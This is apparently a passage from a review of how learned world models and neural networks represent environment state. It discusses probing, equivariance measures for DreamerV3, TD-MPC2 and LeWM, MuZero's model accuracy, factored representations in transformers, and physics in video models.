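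To find which input supplied the parameter, Vakalis froze each trained model and replaced one stream of its input with the same stream from a different episode. If the probe's estimate then went wrong, that stream had supplied the parameter. The frames supplied it in both settings and in every run, so the prediction was wrong. A model trained in the second setting without the frame information still recovered the parameter with an R² of 0.90, so the temporal route was strong enough to work.

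Where a representation gets its information matters when the environment changes. If a robot's representation infers friction from how the floor looks, a slippery floor that looks like a rough one will mislead it, even though the way the robot slides contains the correct information. A designer cannot rule this out by checking which signal contributes more to the loss.

Chance also affects whether a model acquires the parameter. Near the point where the temporal route began to work, 9 of 20 models with identical settings acquired it. With a quarter of the training, none did. Locatello and colleagues likewise found that the random seed had a large effect on disentanglement scores.

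These experiments all used synthetic environments and small models. The probes were linear and had a pass threshold, so they can miss information that is stored nonlinearly or scores below the threshold. In one comparison, temporal information failed the probe but still improved the model's predictions slightly. The experiments establish the match between targets and stored coordinates only for linear targets. They also do not measure disentanglement, because a code that mixed all four coordinates by a rotation would get the same R² for the full closure.

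### Whether predictions follow the world

A code may contain the right variables while the world model wrongly predicts how they change. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) measure this with the equivariance condition. They call a world model faithful if its predictions meet this condition and different world states have different codes. The second requirement rules out a constant code.

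Their measure starts from an encoded observation, uses the model to predict forward through a recorded series of agent actions, and compares the final predicted code with the code computed from the real observations. The score is an R², where 100% means perfect agreement. They applied it to three kinds of world model (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three simple simulated control tasks, with four training runs for each combination.

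In one task, the agent must swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it. TD-MPC2 scored 97% after ten steps when it received the true state, but only 30% when it received images. Its controller solved the task with either input. When the researchers removed the networks that predict reward and value and recommend actions, and planned with the transition model alone, the image-based agent's reward fell sharply, so those networks had been compensating for an inaccurate model.

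LeWM showed the opposite pattern, scoring 97% after ten steps from images but earning a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from true states. It has no policy network to compensate for poor predictions, and swinging up the pole requires accurate predictions over much longer than ten steps.

Probes don't detect some of these failures. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the transitions of a perfect simulator, a probe still recovered the state perfectly from each code, even though the reward fell. The consistency score, however, can be misleadingly low. It collapsed when the transitions were exact but the encoder was slightly inaccurate, even though the reward stayed high.

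Images are difficult partly because a single image does not show velocity. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's score after ten steps from 30% to 81% but did not help DreamerV3. The form of the observation also matters. The researchers replaced the images with the true state, scrambled by up to three reversible layers. LeWM solved the task with one layer but not with two or three, although its input always contained the complete state.

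Equivariance is easier to achieve in very simple worlds. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) combines an inverse model with a model that predicts the next code. In a world with a single moving dot, the predicted codes stayed close to the encoded ones over five steps. The code varied mainly along as many dimensions as the agent could control, and it left out distractors that the agent could not control.

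MuZero's model has to predict only rewards, values and action choices correctly, so it is not trained for this kind of accuracy. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether it predicts even rewards accurately. They trained 80 agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, and compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the real rewards. For the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate over a few steps and less accurate over longer periods. They also checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and found that the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

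MuZero's search normally favours actions that a policy network recommends. Jinke He and colleagues instead gave all actions equal weight and estimated values by random play inside the model. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it was much worse than the same search with the true simulator. The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is reasonably accurate. MuZero's model is value equivalent, at best, for policies close to the agent's own, so an agent could not rely on it to reach a new goal that required unfamiliar actions.

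### What models fall back on in a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note that an ordinary probe may find several descriptions of the state in the same internal representation, and does not show which one the model uses. They therefore examine how a model generalises when it learns something new from a few examples.

One of their worlds is a line of five positions, numbered from 1, with the moves left, right and stay. The researchers train a model to continue sequences of legal moves. They then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly train the model on a few sequences to output the label of the position where each one ends. From position 1, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3, so a model that relies on position should give them the same label even if it was trained on the label for only one of them.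 On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 for this kind of agreement and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78. Both had always produced legal moves in the original task.

The models seem to rely partly on which moves are legal next. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, and only the two ends differ. In the board game Othello, a model that had to output the board often produced a wrong one that had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Grouping states by their legal moves resembles stopping the bisimulation procedure after its first round, when it has separated states by their immediate differences but not yet by where they lead.

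Vafa and colleagues took a transformer that predicted planetary orbits with an R² above 0.9999 and trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They then searched for a formula that matched its outputs. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. With a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

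These tests measure what a model uses after brief retraining. The representation might still contain the state in a form that the model cannot learn to use from a few examples. For a designer who wants to reuse the representation, this makes little practical difference. In Othello, models with better scores also learned new tasks about the board more successfully. However, all of them were sequence models, and none had to act to earn a reward.

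*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with identical outputs. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, here a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The second had the same architecture, but the researchers trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to copy the finished picture.

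Because the input is just a position, one can display each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones. Changing certain individual weights opened the skull's mouth or closed one eye. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any weight distorted the skull in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate pieces handle the same regularity, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another. The difference remained when they tried other coordinate systems and random directions of change, so it is not merely a rotation.

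The comparison proves that a network can produce correct outputs without being well organised, but not how common this problem is. The position paper is based on a few small networks, each of which draws only one picture. The evolved networks also had a long history of other pictures, which the trained ones lacked. Training on many related pictures might have produced more orderly networks.

### Separated factors that nobody required

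Some networks separate factors even when their training objective doesn't require it. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, explain how this can reduce the number of values a model has to track. Suppose two hidden switches are each on or off, and a model must track the probability of each combination. The four probabilities sum to 1, so the model needs three numbers. If the switches are independent given what the model has observed, it needs only two, the probability that each switch is on. The difference grows quickly with more factors. Five processes with three hidden states each require 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers when tracked jointly, but only 5 × 2 = 10 when tracked separately.

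Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from five processes of this size. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked the parts. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the network's activity fell to about 10, whereas a joint code would have needed 135. The network stored the five factors in perpendicular subspaces, so each factor corresponded to a set of directions in the activity rather than to single entries of the activity vector. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, the networks still learned a separated code first, which made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later. The data were synthetic sequences of symbols, so it is still unknown whether images and actions lead to the same result.

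Evidence from large video models is more mixed. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn from unlabelled video. Linear probes could read an object's speed from the early layers and its direction of motion from about a third of the way through the network. But direction was spread over 40 to 50 dimensions. Shifting the representation along one of them left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while shifting it along all of them reduced the error to less than half a degree.

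Joseph and colleagues conclude that these models do not use factorised variables like those in a physics engine. The result counts against compactness, but it is weaker evidence against modularity, since a factor can occupy dozens of dimensions and still be separate from the others. The responses of many of the neurons also varied with direction like sines and cosines, as in the circular code for the grid. The dimensions that encode direction barely overlapped with those that distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, although direction is relevant to that judgement. This finding bears more directly on whether the models reuse their variables.

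Probes can also decode physical information from video generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested three generators and found that probes on their internal states matched, and often outperformed, probes on dedicated encoders at classifying whether a video was physically plausible. This shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the generators store it in separate parts.

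Neuroscientists ask a similar question about the brain. In the 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues describe two ways a neuron might respond to objects such as faces. An "exemplar" neuron fires most for one preferred example and less for anything that differs from it. An "axis" neuron fires in proportion to one feature, such as head shape, and ignores changes in the others, like one coordinate of a disentangled code. In 2021, Higgins and other colleagues compared recordings from single neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain with the coordinates a β-VAE had learned from pictures of faces. They reported that individual neurons matched individual coordinates closely, and more closely than with several rival models.

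Such a match has the same limitation as a probe. It shows that a neuron's firing varies with a feature, but not that the animal uses the neuron to judge that feature. Faces are also an unusually favourable case, because they share one layout and vary in fairly few ways, while an agent's environment may contain any number of objects.
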